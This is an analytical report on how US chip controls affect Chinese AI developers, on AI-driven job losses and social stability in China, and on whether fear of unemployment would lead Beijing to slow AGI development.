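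If Meituan's account of its hardware is accurate, a Chinese developer can get about as close to the frontier without American chips as others get with them. But the account is the company's own, and DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that training without American chips isn't easy. Training on Chinese chips may simply take more time and electricity, which a large company can spare.

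### Money and other causes

The strongest rival explanation is that Chinese AI companies have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two American companies had combined revenue of $105 billion a year by August 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026), which would put the six Chinese companies at around $10 billion. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

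Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute accounted for more than half of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that each company spent two to three times its revenue. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. If it spent twice that, half of it on compute, it had about $105 million for compute, enough to buy roughly 3,000 H100s at their launch price. Z.ai could not have paid for a data centre like Colossus 2 even if Washington had lifted every export control.

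A stronger version of this argument is that the controls hardly matter, because Chinese AI companies couldn't afford many more chips anyway. If they earned a tenth as much revenue as American companies and spent the same multiple of it on compute, they would have a tenth as much compute. China has about a seventh as much.

The argument does not hold for the largest companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance make most of their money from businesses such as shopping, games and advertising, and their reported order for weak graphics cards is worth more than three times the six companies' yearly AI revenue. Companies willing to spend that much on poor chips would presumably have bought good ones. Even Z.ai could now raise a great deal by selling shares, since its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. In 2024 and 2025, the tighter limit was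 probably money for most start-ups and chips for the largest companies.

Revenue also depends partly on chips. A company short of them can't serve as many customers, and it can't charge as much if its model is behind the frontier. In February 2026 OpenAI charged $14 for a million tokens (word fragments) of GPT-5.2's output, while DeepSeek charged 42 cents for the same amount from V3.2-Exp. The controls may therefore have caused part of the revenue gap, though fierce competition among Chinese developers also keeps prices low.

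Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage too, since it held back most of the H200s that Washington had agreed to license.

The French developer Mistral faces no chip controls and can buy Nvidia's best chips. Its Medium 3 model scored about 135 on the ECI in May 2025, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored in January. Medium 3 was not Mistral's largest model and its score is quite uncertain, so the comparison is only suggestive. But unrestricted access to chips isn't enough to put a company at the frontier, and Chinese developers might well have trailed American ones without any controls. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but any estimate of the delay in months is a guess.

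### What a convincing estimate would need

Ideally, researchers would compare today's Chinese models with the ones that would exist if the United States had never restricted chips. Nobody can observe those models, and American models are a bad substitute because American developers also have more money and more customers. The study of the 2007 rule on goods with military uses had a much better comparison group, the products that officials dropped from the list at the last moment. The AI chip rules left no such group because they applied to every developer in China at once.

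The next best option is to compare Chinese developers with one another. The rental rule of November 2026 mainly affects companies that rented a lot of compute abroad, and should do little to a company that has a stockpile or trains on Huawei's chips. One could then estimate

effect of the rule = change in the renters' lag − change in the other companies' lag

If the renters went from seven months behind to eleven while the others went from seven to eight, the rule would have added about three months to the renters' lag. To make this comparison properly, researchers would need to know how much compute each company used before and after the rule, including compute from smuggled chips. They would also need to test every company's models on unpublished questions and allow for differences in revenue and investment. The comparison would take about a year, because the rule would have little effect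 on models already in training when it began.

Distillation makes even this difficult. Anthropic announced its stronger defences a month before the rental rule, so a company that rented chips abroad and copied Claude would suffer from both changes at once. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by looking for companies that only rented chips or only copied Claude.

Chinese developers also learn from one another. If a company with plenty of chips publishes a strong open-weight model, the renters can study it, build on it and catch up. Both groups' lags would then rise and fall together, and the comparison would understate how much the rule had slowed Chinese AI development as a whole. It would also miss slower effects, such as the extra money and customers Huawei gains from the controls.

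The effect may also depend on the year. Developers have typically stopped training frontier models on a chip about four years after its release, and the H800 went on sale in China in early 2023. A study that found almost no effect in 2024, when the H800 was still nearly as good as any chip in America, would be weak evidence about 2027.

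## AI, jobs and social stability in China

A Chinese model seven months behind the American frontier can still do a good deal of office work. Such models are arriving in a job market that was already weak, particularly for young people. There is little firm evidence that AI has eliminated many jobs in China so far, but officials have become much more worried about job losses from AI since 2024. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for caution about how fast AI spreads through industries that employ many people.

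### What the official figures cover

China's workforce is about 725 million people, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) gives an urban unemployment rate of 5.1% for October 2026, and 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59. The government's target for the year is about 5.5%.

Unemployment is much higher among young people. The rate for those aged 16 to 24 was 16.3% in April 2026. It rose to 18.9% in August as new graduates looked for work, then fell to 17.2% in October, according to the Taiwanese report *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (聯合新聞網, 2026). The August figure equalled the highest since China changed how it calculates the rate at the end of 2023, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026). About 12.7 million students, a record, were due to graduate in 2026. About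 70% of unemployed young people are university graduates, according to Huang's *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan* (2026).

The official unemployment rates leave out some people who have lost jobs or are looking for them. The headline rate covers only cities, so it no longer counts a migrant worker who loses a factory job and goes home to the village. That may be one reason the rate for rural migrants in cities, 4.8%, is below the average. The youth rate used to include students who were looking for work. The statistics bureau stopped publishing it after it reached 21.3% in mid-2023, and excluded students when it resumed publication months later. The drop to 18.9% therefore doesn't show that young people are better off than they were in 2023.

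The rates also don't distinguish bad jobs from good ones. The Wire China describes Deng, a 38-year-old licensed accountant who lost his job at a state-owned securities firm after refusing a 30% pay cut. After a year and 27 interviews, he was delivering food by motorcycle for about 160 yuan ($24) on a good day. He would presumably be classified as employed in the official survey.

Flexible workers (platform workers and freelancers) should number about 320 million in 2026, or 44% of the workforce, according to Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates. They have limited social insurance. The government is still encouraging them to join the main urban pension scheme and running pilots of injury insurance for platform workers. Unemployment benefit goes to people who have paid into unemployment insurance, so a driver who hasn't may receive no benefit when work runs out.

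China's official figures make job creation look stronger than it is. The government counted 10.52 million new urban jobs in the first nine months of 2026 and usually reports more than 12 million a year. But the World Bank found only about 21 million net new jobs between 2020 and 2024, or roughly 4 million a year, according to The Straits Times' *Xi’s AI ambitions collide with China’s fragile employment market*. The figures differ mainly because the official count doesn't subtract most lost jobs.

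### The scale of a 2% loss

Suppose AI took the jobs of 2% of Chinese workers in one year:

0.02 × 725 million = 14.5 million people

This is more than the 12 million urban jobs the government aims to create each year, and new graduates need those jobs too. It is also more than three times the World Bank's yearly net figure. Under a July 2026 plan, the government aims to help 25 million unemployed city workers find new jobs by 2030, or 5 million a year. It would have to help workers find jobs almost three times as fast to keep up.

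If 2% of urban workers lost their jobs and none found another, urban unemployment would rise from 5.1% to about 7%. The actual rise would probably be smaller because many of them would take driving or delivery work. But the government would miss its 5.5% target if just one urban worker in 240 lost their job and did not find another.

China has been through worse job losses before. State-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, or about 6 million a year. The economy was growing quickly then, but the north-east, where many of those companies were, has never fully recovered.

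The 2% figure is an illustration, and job losses at that rate would be very fast for the kinds of work that language models do. By some estimates, less than a quarter of Chinese workers have white-collar jobs, or at most about 180 million people. If AI replaced only white-collar workers, a loss of 14.5 million jobs would eliminate at least 8% of white-collar jobs in a single year. A loss on that scale is more plausible if robots and self-driving vehicles also replace manual workers. These machines would threaten the driving and delivery jobs that many unemployed people now fall back on.

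### Has AI already cost jobs?

The most direct evidence comes from job advertisements. Researchers at Peking University analysed more than a million Chinese online postings from 2018 to 2024 and measured each occupation's exposure to large language models, or roughly how much of its work a model could do. Recruitment fell more in highly exposed fields, such as accounting, editing, sales and programming, according to The Straits Times.

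This is consistent with AI replacing workers, but it could have other causes. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so chatbots could have affected only the last two of the seven years. The property crash also reduced the need for salespeople and accountants, and a government crackdown on internet companies hurt programmers. A more convincing test would compare jobs that are exposed to AI with unexposed jobs in the same industry. If AI is responsible, recruitment for the two groups should have moved together before 2023 and diverged afterwards. Fewer advertisements also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, since companies advertise less when fewer people quit.

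Exposure measures the work AI could do, even at companies that don't use it. 李 and 王 (2026), in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a Peking University review of the research, concluded that AI's effects depend partly on whether companies adopt it, and called for better measurement of adoption. Official figures illustrate the problem. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) says that over 30% of manufacturers above a certain size had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Eleven days earlier, *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026), also from Xinhua, had put adoption "across key industries" above 80%.

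Studies of companies give conflicting results on whether AI reduces employment. *关于促进制造企业人工智能应用并保障就业稳定的对策建议* (高, 袁 and 李, 2026), a policy brief from Liaoning University, reports that manufacturers using AI need fewer workers and that their demand for labour is becoming polarised. PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026), which draws on more than a billion job advertisements from around the world, found that the companies with the largest productivity gains had raised pay and hired more people. This doesn't show that AI led to the hiring, because successful companies can afford both AI and new staff. PwC also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells advice on adopting AI. Less encouragingly for graduates, the report found that the junior jobs most exposed to AI are increasingly likely to require skills such as leadership and strategic thinking, which employers used to expect only of senior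 staff.

Unemployment by age fits the idea that AI hurts beginners first, but only weakly. These are the September rates, from 聯合新聞網's *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高* (2026):

| Age | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24, excluding students | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| 25 to 29 | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| 30 to 59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Young people's job prospects got slightly worse, while those of older workers did not change. A record number of graduates could easily produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

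Most of the weakness in China's job market predates AI chatbots. The country created less than half as many net jobs between 2020 and 2024 as in the previous five years, and chatbots were unavailable or new for most of that time. The pandemic and the property slump explain the slowdown much better than AI does. For 2026, Leah Fahy of Capital Economics points to China's growing dependence on exports. Factories need fewer workers for each yuan of output than the rest of the economy, so total employment suffers when exports grow and everything else weakens.

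Dan Wang, a director at Eurasia Group, visited dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 and found that all of them were introducing AI, but she says that job losses from it don't yet show up in national statistics. China has had no waves of mass layoffs like those at American technology companies. Low wages may be one reason. The average office worker earns 93,190 yuan ($13,700) a year, and a clothing manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that his automated equipment sat idle because it cost too much to start up. Low wages probably protect factory workers better than office workers, because replacing a sewing-machine operator takes expensive equipment, while Chinese language models are very cheap to use.

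### How job losses could feed on themselves

Sinification surveyed what Chinese economists have written about AI and found near unanimity that it will hurt jobs and incomes in the near term. Many of them fear a loop:

1. Companies replace workers with AI to cut costs.
2. Those workers earn less and so spend less.
3. Companies sell less, or have to lower their prices.
4. With thinner profits, companies have more reason to replace the workers they still employ.

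Huang Yiping of Peking University has warned of such a vicious cycle. Zhou Tianyong, formerly of the Central Party School, points out that no matter how many goods AI could produce, the question of "who will buy them" would remain. China is particularly vulnerable because demand is already weak and many industries can make more than they can sell.

The size of the damage depends on how strongly each round leads to the next. If every 100 yuan of lost wages causes a further k × 100 yuan of wage cuts, and so on, then

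total loss = 100 ÷ (1 − k)

The total loss is 143 yuan if k is 0.3 and 250 yuan if k is 0.6. Losses level off as long as k is below 1, so a "vicious cycle" need not end in collapse.

Companies would keep k down if they invested what they save on wages or lowered their prices, which would leave customers with more to spend on other things. Selling more abroad would also keep k down. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, suggests that China may expand its foreign markets to offset the loss of demand at home, though its trading partners may not welcome more exports. But k would be higher if most of the gains went to a few rich owners, who spend a smaller share of their income. Vincent Chan of the advisory firm Aletheia Capital worries about this outcome and compares it to the Great Depression.

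China's ageing population could soften AI's effect on jobs or make it worse. Fewer workers enter the job market each year, so the economy can lose some jobs without leaving anyone unemployed. But Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at Yuekai Securities, argues that labour shortages will encourage companies to automate and that an older population will buy fewer services. The number of graduates is still rising, so any labour shortage may be in jobs they don't want.

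The near unanimity Sinification found is about direction. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, calls AI's effect on employment highly uncertain but wants the government to prepare for it in advance.

### How officials came to worry

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked roughly a dozen influential people in the field to rank seven risks from AI over the next decade. He reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the effect on jobs rose from sixth in 2024 to second in 2026, when it almost tied with misinformation for first place.

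Sheehan calls these surveys "very unscientific". With only a dozen participants, replacing a few could change the ranking a good deal. But the participants advise on government regulation and company policy, and official documents changed in the same direction.

He thinks officials had been relaxed about AI because of their own experience. Chinese output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, while whole industries disappeared and people moved on to better jobs. Officials probably expected AI to have the same effect.

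Part of the change came from a dispute over robotaxis in Wuhan. Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service there in 2024, and in late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had been taking the company's business for years, but people online focused on the part about robots. About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and the argument became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media.

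Several people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that the affair had made officials take job losses seriously, which seems a large effect for a short-lived online argument. One person told him that drivers had also organised a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. Sheehan found no trace of this online, so it may be a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence. A strike would explain much of the officials' concern, because the Party pays close attention to collective action. Despite these concerns, Baidu has since taken its robotaxis to at least 22 cities.

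Official statements about AI and jobs then became more frequent and more direct:

| Date | Source | On AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI+ plan | Calls for assessments of the risk to employment |
| September 2025 | AI safety framework | Warns of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor" |
| January 2026 | Labour ministry | Promises a policy document on AI and employment |
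| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Promises to address AI's effect on employment |
| June 2026 | Employment plan for 2026 to 2030 | Orders tracking of the jobs AI creates and destroys |
| October 2026 | State Council guidelines | Urge prudence in labour-intensive industries |

The AI+ plan, set out in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), mainly aims to spread AI through nearly every industry. It calls for over 70% of society to use AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The government was therefore speeding up adoption while starting to worry about the results.

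In its June 2026 employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划*, the State Council says that employment bears on the country's lasting peace and stability, and makes preventing the risk of mass unemployment its bottom line.

Officials are also concerned about public anxiety over AI. In March 2026 a *People's Daily* commentary argued that AI was not taking people's jobs, and *Science and Technology Daily* wrote that anxiety about technology must be "controllable" too. It told online platforms to stop promoting the message that anyone who doesn't use AI will be left behind.

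### Limits on firing people

In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised an arbitration case about a technology company that had dismissed a worker because AI could do the job. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "material change" in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based. The arbitrator ruled that the change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a change of policy. Adopting AI is a business decision, so the dismissal was unlawful and the company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). The bureau added that employers should first try to change the worker's contract, retrain them or move them to another post.

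Other arbitrators are likely to follow the ruling in Beijing and perhaps in other northern provinces, according to a lawyer quoted by Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, an article for ChinaTalk. He doubts that it will protect many people. Companies can wait for staff to leave, use short contracts or hire through agencies. Many workers avoid arbitration because a record of it could put off future employers, and a company that loses may only have to pay the severance it owed anyway. (A friend told Sheehan that workers do often bring such cases and win.)

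The ruling also doesn't help people who are never hired, because a company that stops recruiting junior accountants, for example, hasn't dismissed anyone. AI would be most likely to affect China's unemployed graduates through such cuts in hiring. Delivery workers and drivers without employment contracts aren't covered either.

### The October 2026 guidelines

The State Council published guidelines on 23 October that contain 18 tasks. Under the task that attracted the most attention, officials should be prudent about the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries and minimise disruption to workers. They should give priority to using AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. According to Sinification, such a senior body had not previously called so clearly for slower adoption.

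The State Council's document on AI and employment is mostly softly worded, according to the full text in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026). It encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them find other work. It sets no length for this period and no penalty for companies that ignore it.

The risk assessments are somewhat firmer. In fields where companies need official permission to operate, which probably include robotaxis, officials reviewing an AI project that could cause serious job losses must assess that risk. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, describes the assessments as a request to companies, but the Chinese text places the clearest duty on the officials who review projects. In other fields, assessments are to take place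 as local circumstances allow. A national standard already explains how to do them for generative AI, though it isn't mandatory.

The State Council also wants more AI in the economy. In the same document, it tells local governments to carry out the AI+ plan and universities to expand AI courses exceptionally quickly. The document concerns where and how fast employers use AI and does not limit the development of more capable models, so it is weak evidence about whether China's leaders want AGI.

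### Whether the government can cushion the losses

Local officials have reasons to ignore the call for prudence. Chongqing's plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), aims to pass 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% in 2027. An official who delays an AI project to protect jobs makes these targets harder to reach. Local governments are supposed to both attract business and enforce labour law, and the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee has argued that this conflict is built into the Chinese system.

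State-owned companies can hire people they don't need. Some regions require at least half of the recruits at these companies to be recent graduates. But one group of economists found in 2023 that companies receiving government subsidies employed more people when the money arrived, and that this increase had reversed a year later.

The best precedent for a large rescue of displaced workers comes from the coal industry. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for early retirement and severance, while officials attracted chemical companies that eventually employed more people than the mines. There were no reports of petitions from the workers.

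The same central payment for 14.5 million people would cost 1.1 trillion yuan, nearly as much as the official value of China's core AI industry in 2025. Matching local funds would double the cost. The central government could probably afford its half once, since that half is less than 1% of national output. Local governments are in a much worse position because many are deep in debt and behind on paying civil servants, doctors and teachers. It is also much less clear which new industry would hire the workers. The coal programme helped particular cities where someone could build a chemical plant, while AI might affect accountants and programmers everywhere at once.

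The state promotes retraining for jobs such as labelling data for AI models and making AI videos, but people who have tried these jobs complain online of low pay, repetitive work and certificates that employers don't value. Makers of short AI dramas already produce more than audiences want. Demand for AI engineers is growing quickly, but few laid-off clerks can become engineers.

Cash support would help people whatever job they had lost, and it would weaken the loop between lost wages and lower demand. But Xi Jinping has opposed generous cash support. In a 2021 speech he warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" and criticised Latin American countries for creating a class of lazy people who lived on unearned income. Some of his objection is to governments promising more than they can afford, so he might accept more welfare if AI made China much richer. But Sheehan thinks Xi's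 opposition also reflects a firmer ideological conviction.

Others have proposed that companies pay for, delay or limit layoffs caused by AI. Liu Qingfeng, who runs the AI company iFlytek, suggested special unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI and a delay of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The buffer period in the October guidelines resembles this delay but has no fixed length. Lü Guoquan, of the official trade union federation, listed foreign practices that China could borrow, including a 30% cap on the share of workers in one position that a company may replace, and taxes of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. Several economists worry that a robot tax would discourage companies from modernising. One economist in Sinification's survey said that broader social security reform might take 10 to 20 years.

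Sheehan guesses that the authorities see limits on layoffs as a way to slow job losses and gain time, which seems right. If AI displaces workers slowly, retirement and state hiring could absorb many of them. But a loss of 2% of jobs a year for several years would overwhelm all the measures the government has announced so far.

### What is known about labour protests

The job market may already be causing more unrest. In early 2026, The Straits Times cited data from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, showing that wage protests had risen to their highest level since at least 2023. Wage protesters are usually demanding unpaid wages, a common problem when builders and factories run out of money, so the rise is better evidence of a weak economy than of anger about AI. The data also cover a short period, and a count of protests doesn't show how many people took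 part.

Outsiders can count only the protests they hear about, and Chinese censors remove many reports. More unrest can lead to more censorship, so a lower count might not mean fewer protests. If Wuhan's taxi drivers did paralyse the robotaxis in 2024, researchers can find no evidence of it online.

It is also uncertain how much unemployment would destabilize China. The Party survived 25 million layoffs around the turn of the century, despite protests by workers in the old industrial regions. Those workers could see the rest of the country getting richer, which may have made them more patient than today's graduates would be. Party officials probably know more about the risk of unrest than anyone else, because they have police reports and petition records that outside researchers can't see. They have made preventing mass unemployment a minimum requirement of policy.

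## Whether fear of job losses would make China's leaders hold back from AGI

China's leaders fear mass unemployment, and AGI could cause it. It is tempting to conclude that they will hold back from building AGI, but that conclusion depends on several other claims. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The Party's hold on power rests partly on performance legitimacy, and so on delivering rising living standards and order.
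2. AGI would displace workers faster than the economy could absorb them.
3. China's leaders foresee this.
4. They are able to slow the development of AGI.
5. They would accept the cost of doing so.
6. So they will hold back from AGI.

The claims about legitimacy and displacement are plausible, and evidence is growing that China's leaders take job losses seriously. It is much less likely that they would slow AGI to protect jobs, mostly because they have a less damaging way to do so.

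### Building AGI and deploying it

Almost all job losses from an AI model happen after employers start using it. A government worried about unemployment can therefore let developers build whatever models they like and restrict how employers use them.

So far, Beijing has chosen this kind of restriction. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*, reports that after the Wuhan robotaxi dispute, the authorities stopped approving new Baidu vehicles and the company's expansion into more cities for several months in late 2024. An industry representative also told her that Meituan had limited its autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect its couriers. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the freeze on Baidu. Neither measure stopped engineers from improving the software. Scanlon, a researcher at CNAS, makes much the same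 argument about legitimacy and unrest as the one above, but she concludes only that China may spread AI more slowly than people expect.

Restricting the use of AI could also slow its development, because developers pay for training partly out of sales. If officials kept AI out of offices, developers would have less money for the next model, and private investors might not make up the difference. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025. Investors have since become much keener on companies such as Z.ai. Fear of job losses could therefore slow AGI even if no leader decided to slow it. This is probably the best version of the argument, but the state could easily prevent the slowdown by paying for the research itself.

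Open-weight models would also make AGI harder to withhold. Any employer can run one, so officials would have to police millions of companies instead of a few developers. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so building AGI but withholding it would require a big change in how Chinese developers work.

Chinese exporters could also lose orders and lay people off if American factories and software companies used AGI and Chinese ones did not. Sheehan thinks this competitive pressure may be weaker than it was 25 years ago, when China was an easily replaced source of cheap labour, because China now dominates many supply chains. But slowing AGI research at home would not relieve the pressure and might make it worse.

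### Growth is performance too

Scanlon argues that officials care what people think, citing field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of citizens' queries, compared with 22% in the United States. Chinese officials do seem to pay attention to complaints, but answering a query is a much smaller concession than giving up a national technology programme.

Hao Chen, a political economist at Harvard, is less convinced that officials feel this pressure. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he says his research with Meg Rithmire found that local officials had little to say about workers losing their jobs to AI. He attributes this partly to a long tradition of treating technology as progress, and partly to the hukou, the household registration that determines where a person can claim public services. China's AI companies are concentrated in a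 few rich cities that depend on migrant workers. Most of those workers are registered elsewhere, so the cities' officials have no formal political responsibility for them.

Chen and Scanlon could both be right if officials respond to registered residents and neglect migrants. National leaders can't neglect migrants, because those who go home without a job are still in China.

The bigger problem for the argument is that the Party's legitimacy also depends on growth, and its leaders think AI will provide it. The end of 2022 was a fair test of what they do under pressure. Growth that year was 3.1%, the second lowest in at least four decades, and people were protesting against Covid lockdowns. ChatGPT had just shown that Chinese developers were behind. Singer and Sheehan describe how Beijing responded by relaxing its control over AI. In April 2023 regulators drafted rules that would have required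 all of a model's training data and output to be true and accurate, which is effectively impossible. After companies and scholars objected, the final version in July was much less strict.

Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a cycle in which China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. The disruption argument predicts that a weak economy will make leaders more cautious about AI, but between 2017 and early 2025 it made them less cautious. This doesn't refute the argument, because the rules in question were mostly about political content, and few officials thought in 2023 that chatbots would take many jobs. The cycle also gives no clear forecast now, because China is in an unusual position: its AI companies look strong while the wider economy is weak.

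### Whether AGI would displace workers too fast

In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. AGI would by definition do nearly all cognitive work, so a laid-off accountant who retrained as an analyst would be competing with the same system. According to Scanlon, the labour economist Cai Fang argued in February 2026 that AI would increasingly replace all human jobs. He wanted the government to explore a universal basic income and to subsidise "Baumol jobs", such as those in the performing arts, where productivity hardly rises. He also suggested supporting businesses with nostalgic value, such as bookshops.

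Manual workers would probably have longer to adapt. Chen points out that a humanoid robot's hand is still much clumsier than a person's, and that a robot on a production line has to judge distances and anticipate moving objects, which models trained on text do badly. He talks about solving these problems in five to ten years, if at all. AGI could therefore threaten office workers well before it threatens carpenters and electricians.

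Office workers and the graduates who hope to join them matter politically. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer discusses the gaokao, the university entrance exam that has long given young people from any background a route to a better life. A student who starts a degree at 18 may find at 22 that AI has transformed the field. If the best students do everything required of them and still can't find work, the Party will have broken its promise to the families who believed in it most.

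Singer acknowledges that AI could also create white-collar jobs nobody has thought of yet. Chen says there are no credible estimates of the net effect for China or anywhere else. Even if the pessimists are right about AGI, how fast it displaces workers depends on how quickly employers adopt it, and officials can influence that.

### What leaders have said about powerful AI

Chinese leaders often talk about AI, usually as an industry or a strategic technology and rarely as something that might match people at everything. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people, holds regular study sessions with outside experts. 聯合新聞網 reports that AI is the only frontier technology to have been the subject of two sessions, in October 2018 and April 2025. At the first, Xi called AI an important way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. At the second,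 he told officials to emphasise applications and concentrate resources on advanced chips and basic software. He also warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks, according to Singer and Sheehan.

The Politburo also held a study session on "high-quality full employment" in May 2024, according to 人民网's list of sessions. The leadership plainly cares about both AI and employment, but that doesn't show it has connected them.

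Xi spoke enthusiastically about AI in 2026. In January he described it as an "epoch-making technological transformation" but warned provinces about reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. He gave his fullest recent account of his views on AI in a July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He called AI a new engine of world growth and said it must always remain under human control. None of the speech's four main points mentions AGI or job losses.

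Two weeks later the Politburo called for deeper implementation of the AI+ plan, the Chinese business news site 界面新闻 reported. In October Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI, Xinhua reported in *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

When China's leaders express fear of advanced AI, they mostly talk about losing control of it. Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In September an official standards body published a new safety framework that described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* notes that Amodei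 had just given the same trend as a reason for slowing down. If Beijing ever restrains its most advanced developers, it seems more likely to do so because of safety than unemployment.

Sheehan has heard a rumour that He Lifeng, a vice premier who previously ran the main economic planning agency, became worried about AI's effect on employment and commissioned a study of it. Singer mentions a similar rumour about the agency itself. Sheehan and Singer are colleagues and may have heard it from the same people, and Sheehan warns his readers to treat it sceptically. He Lifeng's concern would matter because he is also the US Treasury secretary's counterpart in talks on AI. But a study of job losses could just as easily lead the government to improve unemployment insurance as to slow AI research.

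DeepSeek and Alibaba have both publicly named AGI as a goal. Founders can say this to attract engineers and investors, so it is little evidence of what the Politburo believes. But China's leaders do tolerate the ambition. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, they have invited AI founders to high-level Party meetings, which they would be unlikely to do if they objected to the founders' stated goal.

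China's leaders may give priority to diffusion because they think AGI is far off or expect to copy it once someone else has built it, not because they don't want it. Chen doesn't regard diffusion and AGI as alternatives, and expects better models and wider use to reinforce each other. It is also diffusion that puts people out of work. A government whose main worry about AI was unemployment would pay for research and go slowly on adoption, but Beijing has set ambitious adoption targets.

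### Whether Beijing could slow AGI

China's government could stop Chinese companies from training larger models. During its crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, it halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. More recently, provincial authorities have reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff have had to hand over their passports. These measures were meant to protect secrets, but the government could presumably use similar powers to stop a training run.

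Deciding what to stop would be harder. There is no point at which a model obviously becomes AGI, and the improvements that lead towards it also make better products. At an event in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, suggested restricting only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned at the same event that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross such a limit. Gao's test would also not protect jobs, since a system that stayed within its design limits and never rewrote its goals could still replace many clerks.

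Beijing also can't slow anyone else down. If American companies build AGI on their own schedule, Chinese restraint delays only Chinese AGI.

### When restraint would pay

The choice can be put as a simple condition, which is only illustrative because nobody can measure the quantities in it. Compared with building AGI and deploying it at full speed, restraint pays when

U > G + S

where U is the expected cost of the unrest that restraint would prevent, G is the growth that China would lose, and S is the security cost of falling behind the United States. U depends on both the probability of serious unrest and the damage it would do.

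G is large for China because its workforce is ageing and its economy is weak. Singer notes that AI could help with both. AGI could do the work of retirees who are not replaced, and the extra output could help pay for their pensions. But people retire gradually over decades, while AGI could displace office workers in a few years.

Singer suggests that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a corresponding increase in social disruption. If so, China's leaders will probably speed up adoption only until the extra growth is no longer worth the extra disruption. They could control the pace of adoption without limiting AI research at all.

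Holding back from AGI would weaken China's security, including its military power, and Chinese officials appear to think the harm would be great. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had become the main field of technological competition and a new arena of rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a core capability for national sovereignty, according to Enikos, a Greek news site.

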